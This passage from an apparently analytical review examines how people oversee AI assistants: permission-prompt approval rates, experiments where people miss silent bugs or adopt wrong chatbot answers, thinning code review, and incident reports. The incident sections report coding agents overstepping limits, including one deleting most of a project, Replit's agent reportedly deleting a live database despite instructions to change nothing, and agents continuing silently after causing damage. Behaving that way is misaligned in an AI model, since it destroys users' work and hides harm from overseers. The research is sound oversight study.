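However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't give the size of either group or say whether the command's timing was random. If the command appeared after a set time, for instance, testers who approved everything without reading it would have got through more prompts by then, so the late group would include more of these testers.

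The decline also explains only a small part of the failure. Five in six testers approved a dangerous command early on, before a long run of harmless prompts could have made them less vigilant. They may have brought a habit of approving from their own work, or they may have seen little reason to protect a project that wasn't theirs, in which case their approvals would be sensible on the cost-benefit account. But people who know they are being evaluated might take more care than usual, so it is hard to say whether programmers at work would do better or worse.

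The result suited Anthropic, which used it to argue for replacing most permission prompts with an automated check, so an independent replication on people's own projects would be a useful check on the figure. Each session included only one dangerous command, which for the late group meant at most one in fifty prompts. No group saw dangerous commands more often or at predictable points, so the study can't show whether rarity or unpredictability made the testers careless.

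People blocked a far larger share of bad actions in an experiment where such actions were common. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. Thirty of them allowed one of the seven, a phone call to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Without that call, the rate rises to 68%, five times the rate among Anthropic's testers.

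A fault rate of 39% probably helped, as both accounts predict. But Yan's prompts also described each action in plain words, including the amount or the recipient, whereas people have to decipher a shell command. The study also took about 11 minutes and began with questions about what participants would want an assistant to do without asking.

A second group in that study wrote standing rules before the day began. For each of four kinds of action (spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information), they chose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67% of the overreaching actions that the assistant asked them about. The group without rules approved 40%. Part of the gap arose because "never" rules had already blocked the actions that people disliked most. Even with those blocked actions included in the total, 60% of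 the overreaching actions went ahead.

These participants faced about 11 prompts on average instead of 18, so cutting the number of prompts did not make people more careful with the rest. Writing the rules may have made them feel protected already. This evidence is limited because Yan recruited extra people for the rules group after random assignment ended, and the groups differed in several ways.

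### Checks that could not find the fault

Finding a bug takes more skill than refusing a dangerous command, which takes one click. In the main experiment of *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people who knew at least basic Python used a coding agent for six short tasks. In each set of three tasks, the agent delivered one correct solution, one with a visible fault that failed the supplied tests, and one with a silent fault that passed them. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions.

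Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults, or 39%. In 65 of the 71 cases, they checked the work beyond running the compulsory tests, but often in ways that couldn't have exposed the fault.

In one task, the agent's code for tracking a customer's balance ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In 23 cases across the silent-fault tasks, participants went no further than general checks, such as rerunning an example or telling the agent to check its own work. In five more, they tested for some other problem. They produced evidence of the fault in 35 cases, but failed to recognise it in five of these and failed to repair the fault in another four.

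Participants were also confident in most of the solutions whose silent faults they missed, rating their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 cases (79%). Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a little more informative. The sixteen participants who caught one silent fault and missed another rated their checking as more thorough, on average, for the one they caught, but catching it may have made the check feel more thorough. Tasks where participants caught the fault also took longer, averaging 10.8 minutes against 5.8 for the others, though some of the extra time must have gone on repairs.

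These results complicate the claim that people check less, because a person can check every output and still catch few of the faults if *d*, the chance that a check finds a fault, is low. In the earlier example of a 5-minute check and a 200-minute loss, lowering *d* from 0.7 to 0.39 raises the fault rate at which checking becomes worthwhile from 3.6% to 6.4%. Programmers who are bad at finding faults therefore have less reason to look for them, but this only applies if they know they are bad at it, and most of the participants who missed a fault evidently did not know.

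Programmers can judge AI output poorly even when judging it is their only task. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 Python programmers on AI-written assertions. An assertion is a line of code stating what should be true at some point in a program, for instance that an exported file has as many rows as the original table. The programmers judged 74% of correct assertions accurately but only 49% of incorrect ones, and they were similarly confident in both cases. If each judgement was a yes or no, their sensitivity (*d′*) was about 0.6, compared with 3 for the viewer in the earlier calculation about rare targets. Explanations in ordinary language did not help overall.

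Comparing an assistant's work with one's own understanding also takes effort. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), AI help with understanding code increased people's workload. According to the paper, this was because they had to deal with the AI and compare its output with their own understanding while still reading the code. The extra load was about the same for short and long pieces of code, and experience with the programming language did not significantly reduce it. Experience did help with detection in *Looks Fine to Me*, where beginners fixed 17% of the silent faults and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

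In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 55 students a tool that suggested the next line of code and occasionally offered a deliberately wrong one, such as counting down where the program should count up. Students who accepted a larger share of suggestions by pressing tab also accepted more of the wrong ones (a correlation of 0.73). Some of that correlation is automatic, because anyone who accepts every suggestion also accepts the wrong ones. Students may also have noticed wrong lines later, when they ran the program, but the measure didn't count this.

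Some people do check an AI assistant's work carefully. In *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026), 16 participants had an AI write their code, and 11 of them then manually checked whether it was sound and followed the approach they had in mind. The assistant had finished the earlier stages quickly, which left more time for checking. Programmers may not have that extra time if their managers expect twice as many changes a week.

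### Following wrong answers

The writer with the bridge has a different problem, because no test can catch a false date. In the experiments closest to this case, people answered questions with a chatbot that was sometimes, or nearly always, wrong.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments with 1,372 people and 9,593 answers in all. The experiments used puzzles that invite a quick wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball seems to cost 10 cents but costs 5. In the first experiment, 238 people could consult a chatbot and 121 could not. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random.

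People consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they adopted 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71% of the puzzles where its answer was correct and 32% of those where its answer was wrong, including puzzles on which they didn't consult it. Access to the chatbot raised average confidence from 65 to 77 out of 100, and people who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident. Shaw and Nave call this uncritical adoption of an AI's answers "cognitive surrender".

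The figure of 80% overstates how much the chatbot stopped people from thinking. Its wrong answers were ones people tend to reach by themselves, and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Someone could carelessly work out an answer of 10 cents to the bat-and-ball puzzle, then see the same answer from the chatbot. The fall from 46% to 32% is a better measure of the harm.

Relying on this chatbot may also have been reasonable. Averaged over its correct and wrong answers, people with access to it solved about 51% of the puzzles, slightly more than people without it, and probably with less effort. In that experiment, they were not paid for accuracy or told which answers were wrong. The chatbot's 50% fault rate was a weaker reason to check than it might seem, because these users were wrong about as often themselves.

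*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people, some of them with access to an AI assistant that was nearly always wrong, answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated feature. They could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, people without the assistant declined 36% of the time, and people with it declined 6% of the time. In a later experiment, access to the assistant reduced correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100.

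The same thing happened when the advice appeared unrequested, and the share of declined questions fell from 35% to 1%. So people don't need a habit of asking for advice to trust it in this way. A writer who would otherwise have left out the bridge's opening date, or written "in the 1880s", may print an exact year just because a search page displayed one.

Intermittent success during the task isn't needed either, since this assistant hardly ever succeeded. But participants never learned how often it failed, and they had probably used chatbots that were usually right. Several leading models answer most of these film questions correctly. Participants' trust may have come from chatbots' past successes, which an experiment with six questions can't examine.

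Marcoccia and colleagues also tested whether money helps. When participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, they consulted the assistant on 4.9 of six questions instead of 5.4, and their share of correct answers rose from 10% to 17%. They didn't decline significantly more often. In the next experiment, reminding participants of the payment before every question raised that share from 2% to 8%, but people who had the same reminders and no assistant declined 41% of the time.

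### Finding out that the assistant was wrong

Shaw and Nave got a larger improvement in their third experiment by combining payment with feedback. One group received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned right after each puzzle whether they had solved it. This group rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group. They also accepted slightly more of its correct answers, so they had become better at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

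People given payment and feedback rejected more of the chatbot's bad advice, but this may have had little to do with monitoring the chatbot. Payment and feedback also raised their success rate from 42% to 64% on a puzzle they had to solve alone, and anyone who solves a puzzle independently will reject a wrong answer to it. Wrong answers from the chatbot also did no less damage in this group, lowering success by about 19 percentage points compared with working alone, against about 12 points in the control group.

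Because the same people got both payment and feedback, the experiment can't separate their effects. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) varied only the feedback. Participants answered science and logic questions, then discussed five of them with an adviser that argued for an assigned answer. In the first four discussions, the adviser was always right, right half the time, or always wrong. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how often participants switched to its answer.

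| Experiment | Told the correct answer each time? | Adviser previously always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, on a question the participant was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Second, on a question the participant was unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Third, on a question the participant had confidently got right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| Third, on a question the participant had confidently got right | No | 38% | – | 48% |
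| Fourth, on a question the participant felt confident about | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

People who learned the correct answers trusted the adviser according to its record. For people who didn't get that feedback, an adviser that had been wrong all four times was as persuasive as one that had never been wrong. The difference between 38% and 48% in the third experiment was not statistically significant. That experiment assigned people to feedback at random, so differences between groups of students probably don't explain the results.

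Trust mostly started high and fell when people learned of errors. In the first experiment, an adviser that was right half the time won 77% of its disagreements in the first discussion and 54% in the fourth. This pattern doesn't fit the slot-machine comparison very well. If a mixture of successes and failures were especially compelling, people should have trusted the mixed adviser at least as much as the one that was always right. They trusted it less, as its lower accuracy would suggest, though the gap between 95% and 80% was not statistically significant on that measure.

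Jones and colleagues instructed the adviser to be as persuasive as possible, and participants had to talk to it. An ordinary chatbot doesn't usually try to persuade people of a false answer. The study's results are therefore better evidence about the effect of feedback than about how often people believe chatbots in daily life.

### How long the warning lasts

Feedback came after every discussion in those experiments, so the warning had no time to fade. *Looks Fine to Me* is more like ordinary work, where an obvious failure comes up now and then. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came directly after a task with a visible fault, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between, so a single success seems to have been enough to undo the warning.

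If this is real, it happened faster than a simple change of belief would suggest. In the earlier example of the updating rule, it took about ten successes to regain the trust lost after one failure. A visible fault may instead make a person more alert only until something goes right, whatever they now believe about the agent's reliability.

The evidence is thin, however. The 11 tasks came from six people, the difference was only just statistically significant (*p* = .046), and the paper itself calls it suggestive. Taking all the tasks together, participants fixed 39% of the silent faults that came before the visible failure in a round and 40% of those that came after. (The second figure implies 14 of 35 faults, while the two smaller groups add up to 13, so one of the counts may be off by one.)

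That overall comparison is also confounded. Half of the faults in the "before" group came in the second round, after everyone had encountered a visible failure in the first. The faults also varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%, but the difference between the two smaller groups remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

A different kind of warning had a larger effect. After the first three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had been wrong. They fixed 51% of the silent faults in the second round, up from 28% in the first. More of their checks produced evidence of the fault (57%, up from 42%) and they were better at recognising it, though they did not check more often. Their confidence hardly changed.

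Everyone saw these results, so practice could explain some of the improvement. One participant said that failing a task had made them suspect "a trap in the questions", which makes more sense in an experiment than at work. Seeing the results doesn't seem to have helped the six people who always had a correct task between the visible failure and the silent fault. In the second round they fixed at most one fault in five, while everyone else fixed at least 17 in 30. Either the order of the tasks mattered a great deal or those six were weaker programmers to begin with.

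Still, the experiments agree that faults do little to reduce trust when nobody reveals them. People kept trusting an adviser that was always wrong, and more wrong answers from a chatbot didn't noticeably lower their confidence. A fault can't make people more careful if they never find out about it. A programmer may learn of one from a failed test or a customer's complaint, but the writer may not find out until someone who remembers when the bridge opened writes in.

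### The missing comparison

None of these experiments isolates the effect of unpredictability by varying the pattern of an assistant's successes while keeping its average success rate the same. A brief search found no experiment that does, though one may exist. Jones and colleagues changed how often the adviser was right. Shaw and Nave kept the average near one half but made the errors random for all participants. *Looks Fine to Me* comes closest, because all its participants saw the same mix of faults in different orders, but no group could tell beforehand which task would contain the silent fault.

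The 1993 flight-simulation experiment compared constant and variable reliability at the same average, which shows that this kind of study is feasible. A similar study of coding agents could give two groups of programmers an agent that gets one change in ten wrong. The agent's bugs would be scattered across all its work for one group and confined to database changes for the other. The stakes and the difficulty of the bugs would need to be the same for both groups, and the researchers would record which files each programmer opened and which bugs they caught.

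Experimenters should also tell half of the programmers in each group which faults they missed. Programmers who aren't told may not notice that the faults cluster in the database changes, so they could find the predictable agent's faults just as hard to predict as the random agent's.

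## Usage records and reported failures of AI assistants

Records of everyday use cover people working on their own projects, where a missed fault can do real damage. They show users letting coding agents do more without asking permission, and reviewers commenting on a smaller share of the code. They rarely show whether people catch a smaller share of the faults, because nobody planted or counted the faults.

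### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

In early 2026 Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for permission by default before it changed a file or ran a command. Users could also let it run without asking, which Anthropic calls full auto-approval. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does from a user's message until it next stops.

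These figures could mean that users become less vigilant because letting the agent continue leads to good work and checking it turns up few problems. Anthropic prefers another reading, in which new users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong.

The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of watching than it seems, because a person who approves each step can also stop the agent by refusing a prompt, while a person who uses auto-approval can only interrupt. If a turn contained five permission prompts and the user refused 3% of them, the average that Anthropic later reported, about 14% of turns would include a refusal. Auto-approval removes those refusals, and four more interruptions per hundred turns would not replace them. The Decoder, a news site, summarised the same data as showing that experienced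 users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

Many interruptions are also unrelated to faults. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32% of them the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users interrupted because they already had the help they needed or had changed their requirements. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they interrupt to supply context or a correction in only about 3% of turns.

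Anthropic mentions two further explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more steering, and new users may approve each step only because that was the default setting. New and experienced users may also be different kinds of people. The data cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have used auto-approval from their first week.

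The work itself changed over the same months. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent deploying, configuring and running software rose from 14% to 21%. Some of the apparent effect of experience may therefore come from changes in the tasks people gave the agent.

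To tell the two readings apart, Anthropic would need to follow the same people over time, compare similar tasks, and identify the turns in which the agent did something harmful. If experienced users have switched from approving actions to watching the agent, they should stop at least as large a share of harmful actions as new users do, and stop them before they cause damage. If experienced users have become less vigilant, they should stop a smaller share, and more of their interruptions should come too late or for unrelated reasons such as impatience.

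Some of the decline in intervention is probably sensible. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The cost-benefit account predicts that change, but it fits less well with data from the company's public API, which other businesses use to build on its models. There, people were involved in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when a task has many steps.

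### Asking again after a failure

Usage records provide less evidence about persistence. Average use of Claude Code was 20 hours a week in Anthropic's June analysis, but people would also use a reliable tool heavily. A typical session has only about four turns, unlike a long run of pulls on a slot machine.

The same analysis looked at sessions that hit trouble, such as an error, a failed test or a frustrated user. When the user seemed to be a novice at the task, 19% of those sessions failed with no code written, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Experts reached a verified success in 15% of troubled sessions, compared with 4% for novices. The users who gave up least were therefore also the most likely to succeed if they carried on. This pattern fits users who judge whether another try is worthwhile better than it fits users hooked by irregular success, though the analysis did not count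 how many times anyone repeated a failed request.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

By August 2026, Anthropic had reported that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts and that many seemed to be clicking through by reflex. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic post, gave a figure of 93%. The share of prompts that users refused therefore fell from 7% to 3%, which could mean that users became less careful or that the agent behaved better.

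An approval rate can't distinguish between these without the fault rate. Let *f* be the share of prompts that are dangerous, *k* the share of dangerous prompts that the user refuses (the catch rate), and *r* the share of harmless prompts that the user refuses anyway, perhaps after a change of mind. Then

share refused = *f*·*k* + (1 − *f*)·*r*.

Very different overseers can produce the same 3%:

| Dangerous prompts (*f*) | Dangerous prompts refused (*k*) | Harmless prompts refused (*r*) | Approval rate |
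|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100% | 0% | 97% |
| 20% | 15% | 0% | 97% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 2.9% | 97% |
| 0.1% | 0% | 3% | 97% |

The overseer in the first row makes no mistakes, while the one in the second approves 17 dangerous commands in every hundred prompts. When danger is rare, vigilance barely changes the approval rate. If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, catching every dangerous command instead of none lowers the rate by a tenth of a percentage point. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers is more informative because the researchers knew which command was dangerous.

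Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code put to them, 13 times the rate for single permissions, so they don't approve everything by reflex. A plan is in ordinary language and arrives before the agent has done the work, so reading it takes little effort and can prevent an hour of wasted work. The cost-benefit account therefore predicts that people will read plans more closely than shell commands. But users can also reject a sound plan because they prefer a different approach, and the agent's plans may be wrong more often than its commands are dangerous. Both the 39% rejection rate for plans and the 97% approval rate for single permissions are hard to interpret without knowing how often the plans and commands were faulty.

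Many users have arranged to see fewer permission prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Most of these rules are very broad. About 5% of users allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any code in certain programming languages, which Anthropic considers almost the same thing because a script can do nearly anything. At least once, 62% of users had bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

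Turning off the prompts is a single decision, unlike a lapse of attention at the fiftieth prompt. It can be reasonable if the agent works on a disposable copy of a project, or if the programmer plans to read all the changes at the end. However, the programmer can then no longer refuse a command before it runs, and reading the changes afterwards won't restore a deleted database.

### Harm in flagged sessions

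Anthropic also compared sessions with manual approval to sessions in auto mode, in which an automated check reviews the agent's actions. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

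This does not show that serious harm is more common with manual approval, because Anthropic did not publish the share of all sessions its systems flagged in each mode. If they flagged one manual session in 1,000 and three auto-mode sessions in 1,000, serious harm would occur in 6.3 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 100,000 auto-mode sessions. Serious harm would be more common in auto mode whenever the systems flagged auto-mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones.

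The people who chose auto mode, which was still optional, may also have had different projects from manual users or been more careful in other ways. The data included only accounts that had agreed to share it. Half of the command-line users had rules that let certain commands through without a prompt, so in some sessions counted as manually approved, nobody may have seen the harmful command.

### More code for each reviewer

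Software teams keep relatively good records of how they check code. A programmer usually proposes a change as a *pull request*, which colleagues can comment on before someone merges it into the project. If a merged change causes trouble, a developer may undo it with another pull request, called a *revert*.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with the help of AI. Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company was labelling about 90% of pull requests as AI-written. The researchers' cautious estimate is that AI use itself raised each developer's output by 46%. Meanwhile, human review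 thinned:

| Share of pull requests with | At first | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The totals do not suggest that reviewers stopped caring, although these shares do. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, so the number that received a written human comment rose by roughly two-thirds. The number of reviewers grew by half, and the typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month. The number of pull requests without any human review grew fastest, rising about ninefold.

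He and colleagues also compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After June 2025, the AI-written ones were no less likely to get a human review, and they received about 9% more human comments. If reviewers had become complacent about AI code in particular, those pull requests should have received less human attention. Sheer volume explains the decline better, and it has nothing to do with unpredictable success. However, the data don't include any checking developers did before they opened the pull request, which is an important omission.

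The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, which He and colleagues treat only as evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. That share excludes faults that nobody noticed and faults that developers repaired with a new change instead of undoing the old one. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold at the April 2026 level of AI use, while all pull requests grew 1.8-fold. The researchers couldn't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old bugs or new ones, but developers were no more likely to follow their AI-written changes with a fix than with a new feature over the next two weeks.

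If quality did hold up while human review decreased, the missing reviews may have been catching few serious faults, automated reviewers may have replaced them, or the code may have needed less correction. In any of these cases, less checking per change would have been reasonable. Other companies may have fared worse, since this one had many new projects and no limit on its spending on AI tools.

Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) studied code review in projects run by 224 organisations that develop AI. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level on pull requests with signs of AI use, and to 46% on the rest. But the typical regular contributor was submitting 2.8 times as much code, so the total number of comments may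 have changed little. Pull requests with signs of AI use were also less likely to get a human review, typically by 8.1 percentage points. This gap vanished when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific accounts probably produced it.

Other counts of human review vary so much that they must partly reflect how researchers define it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by agents and found no recorded review for 61%, review only by other agents for 23%, and some human participation for 16%. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) covers 11,048 agent-written pull requests in popular projects, of which only 11% had no human comments. The lack of a recorded review also doesn't prove that nobody looked, since a programmer working alone may read an agent's changes in an editor and merge them without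 commenting.

Reviewers who do look at agents' work are not especially lenient with it. Maintainers rejected 39% of the 11,048 agent pull requests in popular projects. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites research finding that projects accepted agents' pull requests less often than people's, and merged pull requests made with Claude Code less often than those the same developers wrote themselves. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code. These figures don't show what share of faults reviewers catch, because if AI code contains more faults, it should draw more objections even from careless reviewers.

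### Reports of damaged files

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents that had damaged or leaked files, or could do so. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026, and most came from pages where users report software problems. Of the 290, 158 involved confirmed harm. The rest described attacks that researchers had demonstrated, or weaknesses with no known victims.

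Human review, or its absence, was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 reports the agent had automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt told the user too little (some reports fall into both groups). One user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. In the second group, a person might see nothing unusual in a prompt to run a setup script and approve it without knowing what the script contained. Reading the prompt more carefully would not reveal a danger that was in the script.

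Automatic approval therefore appears in 28% of the reports. For comparison, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions in Anthropic's figures started with the prompts off. If that share held for all the tools and dates in the collection, automatic approval would be only slightly more common among the reports than in ordinary use. This comparison can't establish whether automatic approval is dangerous or harmless, because there are only 80 reports, they cover different tools and periods from Anthropic's figures, and some may not mention the setting.

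What people report also depends on what they notice. Users noticed the harm at once in 83% of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell. This figure probably reflects which faults get reported more than how observant users are. Users soon post angrily about a wiped drive but may never report a few lines missing from a file. The agents seldom helped, because in 68% of the cases where their reaction was known, they carried on as if nothing had happened.

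Reports of this kind are becoming more frequent. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogues 199 incidents involving AI agents. Incidents in which nobody was attacking the agent rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, about seven times as many per month. Use was also growing quickly, and Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026. Public interest in such stories may have grown too. Of the 199 incidents, 89 are attacks that researchers demonstrated, with no victim. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), with 487 records, labels demonstrated attacks separately from real losses, such as the live database that Replit's coding agent reportedly deleted in July 2025 after repeated instructions to change nothing.

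### Invented citations

Chatbots sometimes cite court cases, articles or books that don't exist. An invented court case is a silent fault, but a lawyer can find it in about a minute by looking the case up. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, recalls that a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Even if an invented case wasted only 2,000 minutes, about a working week, a one-minute check would be worthwhile whenever more than one citation in 2,000 was false. Skipping that check is hard to defend on the cost-benefit account, unless the lawyer badly underestimates the fault rate.

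Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps the main database of such cases. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives its total as 2,334 on 23 November 2026. The number of new cases fell during the year, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 so far, but it was little more than half over and some cases may not have been added yet. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) describes a separate British list, which reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

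Charlotin largely credits the decline to better AI models and tools, and considers the total fairly small. The counts don't show whether lawyers check more or less than they did. The number of briefs filed with an invented citation depends on how many people draft briefs with AI, how often the AI invents a case, and how often the person catches it. The following made-up figures show how these three factors can offset each other.

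| Situation | Briefs drafted with AI | Drafts with an invented case | Caught before filing | Filed with an invented case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 10% | 80% | 20 |
| More use, same checking | 3,000 | 10% | 80% | 60 |
| Better AI, less checking | 2,000 | 2% | 60% | 16 |

In the second row, bad filings triple although everyone checks as well as before. In the third row, they fall although people miss twice as large a share of the faults. A bad filing is also counted only if it comes to a court's attention. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database covers court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods, not all fake citations in circulation.

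Surveys give a rough measure of how widely AI is used in legal work. Hicks cites one in which 96% of law students and recent graduates working at firms over the summer of 2026 had used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If use rose generally while cases fell, the number of cases per AI-drafted brief has probably fallen, either because the AI made fewer mistakes or because people caught more of them. But the survey is a poor match for the database, because most of the cases involve people representing themselves. They may not know that chatbots invent court decisions, or where to look one up, so their mistakes don't necessarily come from trust built up by earlier successes.

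Research papers offer a much larger sample. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that AI had invented 146,932 of the references from 2025. The rate for 2025 must be higher than one in 755, because the 111 million include references from other years. Invented references rose sharply after AI writing tools became common, and were most frequent in fields that adopted AI quickly and among small teams of early-career authors. Journals and preprint sites caught only a fraction of them. This is good evidence that many false references get past both authors and the people who check their work. It doesn't show that authors check less than they used to, because they rarely had an invented reference to catch before these tools existed.

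Professional firms with a reputation to protect make the same mistake. *A major KPMG report on AI...* (Hale, 2026) describes a case at the consultancy KPMG. Such a firm could measure what share of invented citations its staff catch by keeping the AI's first drafts and comparing the number in each draft with the number in the published version. Repeating this every year would show whether staff were becoming less vigilant.

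## Surveys and interviews on compulsive use, trust and checking

Usage records rarely show why people use AI assistants the way they do, so researchers and reporters have asked them. Some users describe late nights and habits they would like to change, but few describe anything a clinician would call an addiction. Developers who supervise coding agents also say they check less as requests become familiar and deadlines get close, both of which could reduce checking even if the agent's success were predictable.

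### When heavy use counts as addiction

A behavioural addiction is a compulsion to repeat an activity, such as gambling, that doesn't involve a drug. Clinicians look for loss of control, harm to the person's health, work or relationships, and persistence despite that harm. A programmer who works with a coding agent for ten hours a day but sleeps well and finishes projects meets none of these conditions, while one who has lost a job over it, has tried several times to cut back and still prompts until dawn may meet all three. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (Vasiliu, 2026) reviews the research on compulsive chatbot use without treating such use as an established diagnosis.

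By early 2025, researchers had built at least four scales to measure "ChatGPT addiction", all with criteria borrowed from substance use disorders. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, object that such scales can label intensive or habitual use as a disorder. They argue that calling a behaviour addictive requires convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, distress and trouble functioning, and that research on chatbots has not provided it.

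*Association between perceived usefulness of generative AI for learning and generative AI* reports on a scale that 1,869 Chinese university students completed. One item reads "I get frustrated or irritable when I am unable to use generative AI". Agreeing with it may not indicate compulsive use, since many students would say the same of a word processor that crashed the night before a deadline.

Cut-offs can be arbitrary too. *Development and Validation of Artificial Intelligence Addiction Scale for Researchers* presents a scale for academic researchers that counts the top quarter of scores as high. About a quarter of the people whose answers set that threshold therefore score high, however mild their habits are. According to the paper, a high score does not indicate clinical addiction.

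The wider literature has similar problems. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues reviewed 37 studies in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (2026) and found that the studies used "dependence", "addiction" and "overreliance" almost interchangeably. One used "problematic use" to mean plagiarism and cheating. Nearly all the studies relied on questionnaires, and 20 sampled college or university students. Compulsive use tended to accompany loneliness, depression and social anxiety, but most of the studies questioned people only once, so they can't show whether chatbot use causes loneliness or results from it.

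Other researchers take the problem more seriously. UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* describes a study presented in 2026 that found chatbot use was affecting some people's daily lives. The researchers partly blamed the design of chatbots. Both sides could be right, because a few people can have a real problem even if the scales overestimate how many do.

### What people answer

*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) surveyed 114 American adults a year after they took part in an experiment on emotional uses of AI. Participants rated ten statements about problematic use from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). The average rating was 1.62. Seven people (6.1%) averaged above the midpoint of 3, and nobody averaged 4 or more.

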